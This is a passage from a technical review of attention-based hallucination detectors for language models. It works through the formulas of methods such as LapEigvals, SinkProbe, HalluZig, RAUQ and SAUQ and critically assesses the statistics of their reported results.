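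An attention map can also be treated as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as edge weights. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) suspected that hallucinations involve bottlenecks in the flow of information, so they used the Laplacian matrix, a standard tool for finding bottlenecks in graphs. For an attention map $A$, they define it as $L = D - A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for token $i$ is the average attention that the token receives from itself and every later token. Their detector, LapEigvals, takes the $k$ largest eigenvalues of $L$ in each head, compresses the whole list to 512 numbers and trains a logistic regression on them.

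Across three models and six question-answering datasets, LapEigvals reached AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.89, usually better than the other attention features tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the eigenvalues differed significantly between right and wrong TriviaQA answers in 91% of heads. However, even a slight difference is significant with thousands of answers, and the two-sided test counted differences in either direction.

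Computing eigenvalues usually takes some work, but here it takes none. The eigenvalues of $L$ are the values of $\lambda$ for which the determinant of $L - \lambda I$ is zero. The causal mask puts zeros everywhere above the diagonal of $A$, and $D$ has entries only on the diagonal, so $L - \lambda I$ is lower-triangular. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries:

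$$\det(L - \lambda I) = \prod_i (L_{ii} - \lambda).$$

This product is zero exactly when $\lambda$ equals one of the $L_{ii}$, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries $L_{ii} = D_{ii} - A_{ii}$.

In their 2026 paper on sinks, Binkowski and colleagues noticed that $D_{ii}$ is a quantity that researchers already used for another purpose. It is the sink score, the average weight with which Gu and colleagues decided whether a head had a sink. For $T$ tokens numbered from 1,

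$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} A_{ui}, \qquad \lambda_i = s_i - A_{ii}.$$

The published formula divides by $T - i$, which gives the same result when the numbering starts at 0. An eigenvalue is therefore a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. Take a map of three tokens:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Token | Attention received | Sink score | Self-attention | Eigenvalue |
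|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4 | 2.4 / 3 = 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Although the identity is exact, the two features are not interchangeable. Token 1 has the highest sink score, yet its eigenvalue is the lowest of the three. The first token's self-attention is always 1, so its eigenvalue can never be above zero in any example. An eigenvalue is positive only if later tokens attend to a token more, on average, than it attends to itself. Since LapEigvals keeps the largest eigenvalues, it favours such tokens and tends to rank the first-token sink lower.

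### SinkProbe and its narrow margins

The 2026 paper drops the subtraction and uses the sink scores directly. Its detector, SinkProbe, sorts the sink scores within each head, keeps the $k$ largest, joins them across all heads and layers, and trains a logistic regression on them. Binkowski and colleagues present sinks as the common factor behind earlier attention-based detectors. They link sinks to LapEigvals through the identity above. For the lookback ratio, they acknowledge that there is no algebraic relation, only a coupling that arises because the weights in a row sum to 1, so attention to a sink is unavailable to other tokens. Their links to AttentionScore, which needs no labels, and to TOHA, which uses the shape of the attention graph, are similarly loose.

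They compared SinkProbe with six other attention-based detectors on four models, from Llama3.2-3B to the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, and seven datasets. GPT-4.1 judged whether the models' answers were correct, except on GSM8K, where a program checked the final number. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 pairs of model and dataset, with values from 0.76 to 0.90. These are the results for Mistral-Nemo:

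| Dataset | LapEigvals | Lookback Lens | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.811 |
| UMWP (mathematics word problems) | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.876 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 0.860 | 0.866 | 0.878 |
| NQ-Open (search-engine questions) | 0.765 | 0.782 | 0.787 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.790 |
| HaluEvalQA (hallucination benchmark) | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
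| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.806 | 0.804 | 0.821 |

SinkProbe won 23 of 28 comparisons, which suggests a real but small advantage. In 21 of those wins, it beat the runner-up by less than 2%. The spread between test folds was often larger, for example 0.05 for SinkProbe on TruthfulQA. Mistral-Nemo made only 153 mistakes on GSM8K, or about 30 per fold. The researchers also report each method at the best of nine values of $k$, which may slightly favor the methods that have a $k$ to tune. SinkProbe had one clear loss, on UMWP with Llama3.2-3B, where it scored 0.757 against 0.809 for a probe that uses only each token's attention to itself.

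The TriviaQA row is probably the most informative for the claim about coherence. Lookback Lens was close behind SinkProbe there, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.87 across the four models. TriviaQA tests recall, and the prompt contains a question but no passage with the answer. A low lookback ratio on this dataset therefore cannot mean that the model failed to use evidence in the prompt. The ratio still predicts errors, so the rationale for its design cannot fully explain why it works.

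The team then trained a sparse version of SinkProbe, again with a lasso penalty. It kept between 1% and 4% of the features, for example 38 of 6,720 for Llama3.2-3B on GSM8K and 510 of 12,800 for Mistral-Nemo on NQ-Open. Most of the weight fell on middle and final layers. A lasso penalty also discards features that merely duplicate others, so this sparsity doesn't show that only a few heads are responsible for hallucination. Van Dijk tested this directly on TriviaQA by deleting the heads that a sparse probe had ranked highest. Without the top 50 heads, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, which suggests that many heads contain much the same information.

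A sink's effect also depends on its value vector, and is small when that vector is small. Binkowski and colleagues found that in Llama3.2-3B, the middle layers that mattered most to the probe were also those where the sizes of the heads' outputs differed most between hallucinated and correct answers. They conclude that the useful sinks are those with large value vectors. The pattern did not hold in every layer, and they note that it does not establish a cause.

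### Learning from the whole graph

A logistic regression on summary numbers discards most of an attention map. CHARM, the detector that Frasca and colleagues propose, keeps much more of it by using a graph neural network, a type of network that learns from nodes and the links between them. It works as follows:

1. Each token starts with the weights it gives itself in every head. The researchers can add its residual-stream vector from a chosen layer.
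2. Two tokens get a link if any head in any layer puts a weight above 0.05 between them. The link carries the weights from all heads in all layers.
3. A small network converts each link, together with the two tokens it joins, into a list of numbers called a message.
4. Each token adds up or averages the messages from the tokens it attends to, and updates its own numbers.
5. A final network turns these numbers into a score for each token, or averages over the tokens to score the whole answer.

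Frasca and colleagues prove that one round of messages can approximate the lookback ratio as closely as desired if the graph keeps all its links and the texts have a maximum length. On their stricter split, CHARM did somewhat better than Lookback Lens, with AUROCs of 0.748 against 0.719 on document questions and 0.754 against 0.744 on summaries. On whole answers from Mistral-7B, CHARM's attention-only version scored higher than LapEigvals on film trivia (0.80 against 0.73) and mathematics (0.77 against 0.74) but lower on WinoBias, a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns (0.70 against 0.74).

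To test whether the graph mattered, they removed the links and retrained the network. The AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708 on summaries but only from 0.817 to 0.806 on mathematics, where the network could also use residual-stream vectors. Removing the links also removes every weight between different tokens, so this ablation shows that those weights are useful, but not that arranging them as a graph is.

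In another test, they raised the threshold for a link from 0.05 to 0.5, which cut the average number of links on document questions from about 14,900 to 1,100. Each row of an attention map can contain at most one weight above 0.5, so the network received only links that dominated a row in at least one head. The area under the precision-recall curve fell only from 0.403 to 0.384. The many small weights that make up a scattered row therefore added little, although the network could still detect scatter from the absence of a dominant link.

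### Whether comparing layers adds anything

LapEigvals worked better with features from all layers than with features from the best single layer in all three models that Binkowski and colleagues tested. This is weak evidence that agreement between layers matters, because a probe on pooled features can barely detect agreement itself. Suppose one head in layer 10 and one in layer 20 each give a score of 0 or 1, and an output is good exactly when the two scores match. Good outputs then have scores of (0, 0) or (1, 1), and bad ones have (0, 1) or (1, 0). If all four are equally common, a logistic regression, which ranks outputs by a weighted sum of the scores, gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 whatever weights it learns. It can detect that layer 20 usually scores lower than layer 10 in bad outputs, but it can't detect that the scores differ if either layer is equally likely to be the lower one.

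Lookback Lens, LapEigvals, van Dijk's probe and SinkProbe all reach AUROCs of 0.8 and above with logistic regression, in which each layer contributes evidence separately. CHARM could in principle learn to compare layers, since every link carries the weights of all layers, but the main ablations do not test whether it does.

Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, start from an idea much closer to the claim. They suggest that in faithful text, tokens keep attending to the relevant evidence from layer to layer, and that in hallucinated text this pattern breaks down. To measure it, they use zigzag persistence, a method from topology that tracks features of a shape while parts of the shape appear and disappear. The procedure has five steps:

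1. Average the heads in each layer, and keep the strongest 10% of weights as links between tokens. This gives one graph per layer.
2. Move from one layer's graph to the next in two stages: first add all the links of the new layer, then delete the links that only the old layer had.
3. Throughout this sequence, track the loops in the graph, which are closed chains of links such as A–B–C–A. Record the layer where each loop appears and the layer where it breaks.
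4. Discard loops that last fewer than five layers, and summarise the rest in a fixed-length list of numbers. The best summary was a small heat map of when loops start and end.
5. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on these numbers.

For example, suppose layers 1 and 2 both link A to B, B to C and C to A, while layer 3 links B to C, C to D and D to B. The loop A–B–C lasts from layer 1 to layer 2, and the loop B–C–D replaces it in layer 3. Zigzag persistence detects this replacement, but counting loops separately in each layer would show no change, because each layer contains exactly one.

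The table compares HalluZig's heat-map version with the attention-based detectors that Samaga and colleagues ran or whose results they quoted. FAVA is a collection of encyclopedia-style passages with human labels. The paper's main results come from the best of several random seeds, and an appendix gives the means over five seeds.

| Data and model | Rival, AUROC | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, mean |
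|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7b | AttentionScore, 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8b | AttentionScore, 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| FAVA, Vicuna-7b | AttentionScore, 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8b | LapEigvals, 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3b | LapEigvals, 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8b | LapEigvals, 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3b | LapEigvals, 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

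HalluZig beats AttentionScore by a large margin on FAVA, but AttentionScore is not trained, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of tracking layers from the benefit of learning from labels. LapEigvals is a fairer comparison because it is a trained probe on pooled features. Averaged over runs, HalluZig did worse than LapEigvals on NQ-Open with both models. It did better on TruthfulQA, but the labels there were very unbalanced, with 711 answers in one class, 91 in the other and 15 that the judge set aside. Since a fifth of the data was used for testing, the AUROC depends on about 18 answers from the smaller class. Binkowski and colleagues had reported about 0.8 for LapEigvals on the same questions and models. Samaga and colleagues attribute the gap between that result and their own mainly to the labels, and they also used a different sampling temperature.

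In the paper's most relevant experiment, the researchers replaced zigzag persistence, which tracks changes between layers, with ordinary persistent homology, which analyses the shape of each layer's graph in isolation. The zigzag version had a 12.78% higher F1 score, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad outputs caught. This suggests that following links through the layers helps. It doesn't isolate the effect of layer order, because the two versions describe the graphs in different ways and could differ in accuracy for that reason alone. A more direct control would shuffle the layers before building the zigzag and leave everything else unchanged. If the F1 score stayed the same, the classifier would not be relying on the order of the layers.

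The interpretation of the loops also has problems. Samaga and colleagues suggest that long-lived loops reflect a stable concept, and that hallucinations produce many short-lived ones, which they compare to circular reasoning. But the causal mask prevents attention from running in a circle between tokens. In a loop A–B–C, C attends to both A and B, and B attends to A, so the links form a loop only because the method ignores their direction. The fourth step also deletes the short-lived loops that are supposed to mark hallucination. Raising the cut-off from five layers to eleven left the AUROC almost unchanged in their tests, at 0.73 and 0.74, so the classifier appears to work without the short-lived loops.

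HalluZig transferred between models. A classifier trained on Vicuna-7b's attention maps outperformed AttentionScore by 3% when applied to Llama-3-8b's maps, and by 7% when the models were swapped. The passages for both models came from the same collection, so the transfer might be due to the passages rather than to how models hallucinate.

### What a trained probe may have found

Some of the signal is present before the model generates an answer. Van Dijk computed divergence over the prompt alone and predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would answer a TriviaQA question correctly with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 using the answer tokens. The prompt-only result probably reflects something about the question, such as its difficulty or the rarity of its subject, since it cannot reflect a contradiction in the answer. Answer length is another possible explanation, as it alone gives an AUROC of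 0.36 on the same dataset, or 0.64 when the direction of the score is reversed.

The tokens behind SinkProbe's features do not look much like evidence either. The highest-ranked sink is almost always in the prompt and is usually the marker that opens the text. Lower-ranked sinks, which noticeably raised the probe's accuracy, fall more often in the answer, particularly on mathematics problems. Binkowski and colleagues found that the most common top-ranked sinks were mostly special markers, spaces, punctuation and answer-format words. A probe could therefore separate right from wrong answers by how the model formats them, without using what they claim.

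Probes that detect a general sign of incoherence should keep most of their accuracy on new tasks. Frasca and colleagues trained detectors on document questions and tested them on summaries. Lookback Lens's score fell from 0.74 to 0.69, and CHARM's from 0.75 to 0.64. When Lookback Lens was trained on summaries and tested on document questions, its score fell from 0.72 to 0.62. These scores are still above chance, so part of the pattern carries over. But in van Dijk's sparse probes, no head was selected on all four datasets, and no head position recurred in all three models.

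A probe could score well without detecting incoherence. For example, half the questions in a quiz might concern famous people and half obscure ones, with the model making most of its mistakes on the obscure ones. Unusual names break into more tokens than common ones, which changes the attention maps. A probe trained on this quiz would learn to recognise unusual names and could reach a high AUROC. It would wrongly flag a correct answer about a little-known botanist and miss a biography of Einstein that gives two different cities as his birthplace.

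## Scores that need no labelled examples

A score with a fixed formula cannot learn a quiz's shortcuts from training data, although unusual names may still change its value. Its designers must also decide in advance whether a high or a low value indicates an error, so it tests the claim about coherence more directly than a probe does. Several research groups have proposed such scores, but all of them work on single heads or layers, and none measures agreement across layers. Some still need labels to choose the heads, the layer or the alarm threshold.

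### Self-attention as a warning sign

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, proposed AttentionScore, the average logarithm of each token's attention to itself. For a layer with $H$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln A^{(h)}_{ii}.$$

The formula comes from the determinant of the attention map, which is the product of the map's diagonal entries. The three-token map from the earlier Laplacian eigenvalue example had diagonal entries of 1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their logarithms are 0, −1.61 and −1.20, and the score is their average, −0.94. A low score means tokens attend mostly to other tokens, which Binkowski and colleagues describe as the sign of hallucination.

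Dividing by $T$ does not fully remove the effect of length. If every token spreads its attention evenly, token $i$'s attention weight on itself is $1/i$. The score is then −1.51 for a text of 10 tokens and −3.64 for a text of 100, although attention is spread evenly in both.

On the FAVA passages, AttentionScore's AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.72, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for perplexity. These results come from forced scoring, since three models read the same ready-made passages. AttentionScore was computed at layer 21 in Llama-2, layer 19 in Vicuna and layer 23 in Llama-3. Sriramanan and colleagues report that performance can vary widely between layers, so choosing a good one probably requires labelled examples even though the formula does not.

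The score did much worse on errors that the model had written itself. With Llama-2-7B on news summaries from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked unsupported passages, the AUROC was 0.54 on the model's own summaries and between 0.55 and 0.64 on those of four other models. This fits poorly with the claim, which concerns a contradiction inside the model that produces the error. When GPT-3 had inserted errors into sound passages, the best score based on next-token probabilities beat AttentionScore with both Llama-2 (0.77 against 0.70) and Llama-3 (0.79 against 0.72).

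In the SinkProbe comparison, Binkowski and colleagues tested AttentionScore alongside AttnLogDet, a probe trained on labelled examples that takes the same log-determinants as inputs. Unlike AttentionScore, which is a plain average, the probe can ignore one head or reverse another's contribution. AttentionScore had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.77, and AttnLogDet had 0.72 to 0.86. Training added 0.09 on average over the 28 pairs of model and dataset, and 0.15 for Mistral-Nemo on TriviaQA.

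### How far the response sits from the prompt

A score can also use the links between tokens. Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, designed TOHA for answers that should rely on a supplied source. They expect an unsupported answer to be only loosely attached to the prompt. For each head, the calculation has four steps:

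1. Turn the attention weight $w$ between two tokens into a distance, $1 - w$.
2. Set the distances between prompt tokens to zero, so that the prompt acts as a single point.
3. Find the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. This set is a minimum spanning forest.
4. Divide the total length by the number of response tokens.

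Suppose the prompt has tokens A and B, and the response has tokens C and D. C gives 0.7 of its attention to A, 0.1 to B and 0.2 to itself. D gives 0.2 to A, 0.1 to B, 0.6 to C and 0.1 to itself. The shortest link from C to the prompt has length 0.3. D is 0.8 from the prompt but 0.4 from C, so the forest consists of C–A and D–C. Its total length is 0.7, and the score is 0.35. If C instead gave 0.3 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.5 to itself, the C–A link would grow to 0.7 and the score would rise to 0.55, and higher scores indicate hallucination.

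Only the strongest attention links count, so a response token can appear far from the prompt when its attention is spread over many prompt tokens. A token that spreads 80% of its attention evenly over eight prompt tokens is at distance 0.9 from the prompt, but one that gives the same 80% to a single prompt token is at distance 0.2. Attention sinks cause the opposite error. When the marker that opens the prompt receives 90% of a token's attention, the distance is 0.1, even if the head draws nothing from the source.

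TOHA needs labelled examples to choose its attention heads, although it has no learned weights and Bazarova and colleagues describe it as training-free. They rank the heads by how much the average score differs between hallucinated and supported responses in two annotated sets, then use a third annotated set to decide how many of the top six heads to average.

They also have evidence that a head chosen on one dataset may work on another. In Mistral-7B, two of the four best heads were the same for document questions, news summaries and conversational questions. Llama-2-7B also had two heads that recurred across all three, though not the same two as Mistral-7B. Each model has 1,024 heads, so this overlap would almost never occur by chance. Van Dijk found no such recurring heads, but his lasso penalty may have dropped useful heads that duplicated others.

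### Attention to the preceding token

RAUQ, short for Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification, chooses its heads without labels. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* after noticing that in certain heads, attention to the preceding token drops where an answer goes wrong. In one example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VII. The model's answer included a falcon, while the reference answer was gloves and a dagger. In one head in layer 29, attention to the preceding token was fairly high throughout the answer but fell sharply at "falcon".

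To see whether this was typical, they compared good and bad answers to TruthfulQA questions. In each layer, they selected the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token. In those heads, attention to that token differed clearly between good and bad answers, but averaging over all heads removed the difference. The gap was smaller for the token two places back and almost zero for earlier ones. A drop in attention to the preceding token shows only that attention went elsewhere, possibly to an attention sink, the question or an earlier part of the answer.

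RAUQ combines this weight with the model's next-token probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $a_i$ is its attention to the preceding token in the selected head, the confidence in token $i$ is

$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, the first token has a confidence of 0.9 and the second has a probability of 0.8. With an attention weight of 0.5, the second token's confidence is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.23. Each token's confidence is used to calculate the next, so a drop also lowers the confidence of later tokens. For each of a group of middle layers, RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the answer, then takes the highest average.

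Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for most tasks and to 0 for summarisation, so RAUQ is not identical across tasks. When $\alpha$ is 0, the only token probability left in the formula is the first token's.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when a system discards the ones rated most uncertain. Discarding at random gives 0, and always discarding the worst answers first gives 1. Negative values are worse than random. Averaged over four models and three kinds of task, RAUQ had a PRR of 0.41, compared with 0.31 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.07 for AttentionScore.

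Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute AttentionScore's weakness to averaging over all heads and including prompt tokens. Including prompt tokens can be a severe problem when answers are short. With a 300-token prompt and a five-token answer, less than 2% of the terms in the average come from the answer.

### Differences that survive an attention step

Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, propose SAUQ (Spectral Attention Uncertainty Quantification), which keeps RAUQ's recurrence but replaces $a_i$ with a number that describes the whole attention map. This number estimates how well the differences between tokens survive one attention step. A head passes on many of these differences if it gives each token its own mixture of value vectors, and none if every token gets the same mixture.

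For a map $A$ of $n$ tokens, let $\mu_j$ be the average attention that token $j$ receives over all $n$ rows. The Token Difference Operator is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{diag}(\mu)^{-1}A^{\top}A.$$

Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ lie between 0 and 1. The largest is always 1, and it belongs to a pattern that is identical for every token, so it carries no differences. Dividing by $\mu$ matters because of sinks. In the unweighted product $A^{\top}A$, a head that sends all its attention to the first token has a leading eigenvalue of $n$, so a strong sink can dominate the result. SAUQ then computes the participation ratio, which is high when many eigenvalues are of similar size:

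$$PR = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n)^2}{n\,(\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2)}.$$

In a text of two tokens, the first row must be (1, 0). If the second row is (0.2, 0.8), the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.67, and the participation ratio is 0.96. If the second row is (0.8, 0.2), which is closer to the first row, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.11, and the ratio falls to 0.61.

A low participation ratio, which means the rows of the attention map are too similar, reduces SAUQ's confidence. The rows can be too similar because every token attends to the same sink or spreads its attention evenly over a long text. SAUQ therefore treats extreme concentration and extreme scatter as the same kind of failure, which conflicts with the idea that scatter alone is the problem.

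Viganò and colleagues report these average PRRs. The "ten samples" row gives the best of the methods that generate ten answers and compare them.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | Qwen2.5-7B, questions | Qwen2.5-7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore | 0.08 | −0.69 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.35 | −0.26 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Entropy of next-token predictions | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
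| RAUQ | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| SAUQ | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Best method with ten samples | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

AttentionScore's PRR of 0.05 is not comparable with its AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.77, because guessing gives a PRR of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Even allowing for that difference, AttentionScore looked less useful here than in the SinkProbe comparison. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, it had a PRR of only 0.08 here but an AUROC of 0.68 in that comparison. Restricting it to the answer's tokens raised its average PRR on Qwen's questions to 0.20, though almost all of the gain came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On one set of Llama summaries its PRR was −1.00, which suggests that it ranked them in reverse.

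SAUQ is much better than AttentionScore, but on question answering it is only slightly better than next-token entropy. Its clearest success is on Llama's summaries, though about half of its gain over RAUQ there disappeared when Viganò and colleagues compared outputs of similar length.

RAUQ and SAUQ also include the model's next-token probabilities, so their results do not measure attention alone. Using signals based on Laplacian eigenvalues or log-determinants in the same recurrence gave an average of 0.33 on Llama's questions, slightly below the 0.35 for the probability of the whole answer. An attention signal can therefore make the combined score worse.

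A copying task gives better evidence that attention can add information. The model had to copy either a string of zeros or the same string with a single 1. As the strings grew longer, perplexity and next-token entropy became nearly identical for the two cases, but RAUQ and SAUQ still distinguished them. A probe that Viganò and colleagues trained on the largest eigenvalues of the Token Difference Operator reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.87 on four question sets, so the maps seem to contain more information than a fixed formula extracts.

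### Fabricated tool calls and "zero training data"

Language models that act as agents call external tools, such as a payment system or a calendar. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, tried to catch calls that look valid but use an invented function name or a wrong parameter. Many of these errors are contextual hallucinations, because the prompt normally lists the available tools.

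For each layer, Noël averages the heads and ignores the direction of attention to get a single graph. He then computes four features:

- the Fiedler value, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, which is low when some tokens have only weak links to the rest;
- smoothness, which is high when strongly linked tokens have similar vectors;
- spectral entropy, which is high when the tokens' vectors combine many different patterns on the graph;
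- the high-frequency energy ratio, which is high when those vectors change sharply between linked tokens.

Only the Fiedler value depends on attention alone. The other three also use the tokens' vectors inside the model.

A combination of three features from layers 1, 25 and 30 of Llama 3.1 8B caught 86.1% of the fabricated finance-related calls (its recall), and 81.0% of its alarms were correct (its precision). This is the paper's headline result for balanced use, and Noël says the combination used "zero training data".

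The method learns no weights, but Noël used a held-out set of 50 to 100 labelled calls to choose the feature, layer, direction and threshold. He recommends repeating this for each deployment, because thresholds do not transfer between models or to substantially different tools.

With a set this small, the chosen features can easily do well by chance. Llama's 32 layers with four features each give 128 candidates, which can form 341,376 combinations of three. If a fifth of the calls are fabricated, 100 labelled calls contain only about 20 fabrications. The published counts cover all 1,000 calls in each test, so it is unclear whether the calibration calls were separate.

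### False alarms when fabrication is rare

Precision depends on how many calls are fabricated, and in the finance test 613 of the 1,000 were. The detector caught 528 of them. If those made up 81.0% of its alarms, it raised about 652 alarms, of which about 124 were false. There were 387 sound calls, so the false-alarm rate was about 124/387, or 32%.

With recall $r$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a fabricated share of $b$, the precision is

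$$\frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

If only 5% of calls were fabricated, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, then out of 1,000 calls the detector would catch 43 of the 50 fabrications and wrongly flag 304 of the 950 sound calls. Its precision would be 12%, or about seven false alarms for each fabrication caught. The table applies the same calculation to three other results in the paper.

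| Model and type of call | Fabricated | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Precision if 5% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, finance, three features | 61.3% | 86.1% | 81.0% | 32% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, general, one feature | 20.0% | 78.0% | 40.0% | 29% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B, general, five features | 20.7% | 82.1% | 60.5% | 14% | 24% |
| Llama, general, one feature | 21.7% | 98.2% | 23.6% | 88% | 6% |

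The Llama and Qwen finance detectors are almost equally precise at the same rate of fabrication. Llama's appears twice as precise because the rates differed in their test data. Mistral's detector is better, though three of every four alarms would still be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much effort a check takes. Checking might be reasonable before a large bank transfer, but it would be hard to justify for every calendar entry.

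### Does attention turn into noise?

Noël's explanation for these results is close to the claim about coherence. He describes hallucination as a "thermodynamic state change" in which the model's attention becomes noise. His main evidence is the last row of the table, where the smoothness of Llama's layer 26 identified 213 of 217 fabrications. He calls such features near-perfect detectors.

The other numbers for that feature do not support this description. It flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, with a precision of 23.6%. Flagging every call would have given 100% recall and a precision of 21.7%. The feature's AUROC was 0.541, barely better than guessing.

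Other features also differ between fabricated and sound calls, but the difference looks more like a shift in the average than a breakdown. Spectral entropy was higher on average for fabricated calls in all the models Noël tested, but its AUROC in the best layer was only between 0.67 and 0.78, so many fabricated calls had lower entropy than sound ones. The best AUROC on general calls was 0.875 for Qwen, which has half a billion parameters, and 0.845 for Llama, which is sixteen times larger. These results don't fit Noël's suggestion that larger models fail more visibly.

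Noël's comparison with ordinary confidence measures is not quite fair either. He reports that perplexity fails on Qwen, with AUROCs of 0.27 and 0.28, but reversing its direction would give 0.73 and 0.72. He used labels to set the direction of the spectral features, so he should have done the same for perplexity.

Spectral entropy cannot show whether attention itself becomes noisy, because it also changes when the tokens' vectors change but the attention map does not. The Fiedler value depends only on the attention map, but it cannot distinguish completely scattered attention from a perfect sink. For any text of three or more tokens, the resulting graph's Fiedler value is exactly 1/2 both when every token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens and when every token attends only to the first one.

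## Whether scattered attention accompanies contradiction

Researchers tested most of these detectors on outputs labelled wrong or unsupported, but neither label means that there was a contradiction. Testing whether low coherence accompanies a contradiction inside the model requires texts with a known contradiction and a measurement of attention where that contradiction arises.

### Three kinds of conflict

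What a model writes can conflict with three things:

- The source text. The memo puts the board meeting in Leeds, and the summary puts it in London.
- The model's own earlier output. The model writes that Marta has no siblings, then that her brother drove her to the station.
- The knowledge stored in the model. The prompt gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, but the model learned in training that it is Canberra.

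The first two conflicts are easier to look for in an attention map because "Leeds" and "no siblings" are tokens in the text, so a head can attend to them while the model writes "London" or "brother". Stored knowledge is in the model's learned matrices and has no column in the map. It can affect attention only indirectly, by changing the token vectors from which later layers compute their queries and keys. Conflicts with stored knowledge still matter in practice. *Resonant Context Anchoring*, by Zhao, Gao and colleagues, describes models that persist in factual errors because they disregard evidence in the prompt that conflicts with their stored knowledge.

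Unsupported text doesn't necessarily contradict its source. If a memo gives no time for a board meeting and the summary puts it at noon, the time is unsupported but doesn't conflict with the memo. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez point out in *The Map of Misbelief* that detection research often ignores differences between types of hallucination.

### Attention that jumps between neighbouring tokens

The best evidence that scattered attention accompanies contradiction concerns attention to a source text. *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "fragmented" for attention weights that jump up and down between neighbouring tokens within one row. In its example, a Llama model answering a question from a supplied passage wrote "December", although the passage did not mention that month. The model's attention to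 the passage had sharper peaks when it wrote "December" than when it wrote "rainy", which the passage supported.

To measure these jumps, the method treats the row as a signal, like a sound recording. A Fourier transform rewrites the row as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe its broad shape, and fast waves describe differences between neighbouring values. A high-pass filter removes the slow waves, and the score is the length of the remaining vector.

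The fastest possible wave alternates between up and down at every token, which is a frequency of 0.5 cycles per token. Qi and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.45, so in a row of four tokens only this alternating wave passes the filter. Its strength is

$$c = a_1 - a_2 + a_3 - a_4,$$

the filtered row is $\tfrac{c}{4}(1, -1, 1, -1)$, and the score is $|c|/2$. The table gives this score for five rows.

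| Attention row | Entropy (nats) | High-frequency score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.39 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.19 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 1.19 | 0.3 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.94 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

The second and third rows contain the same weights in a different order, so they have the same entropy but different filter scores. This sensitivity to order is an advantage of the filter. Qi and colleagues show a supported and an unsupported token whose attention to the source has equal entropy but quite different high-frequency scores.

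The last row of the table is a problem for their interpretation, because the highest score goes to a head that attends to a single token. This is true of attention rows of any length. If the weights sum to 1, no frequency can have a strength above 1, and a single spike reaches 1 at every frequency. A high score can therefore mean sharp focus on one token, such as an attention sink, while perfectly even attention, the most scattered possible, scores zero.

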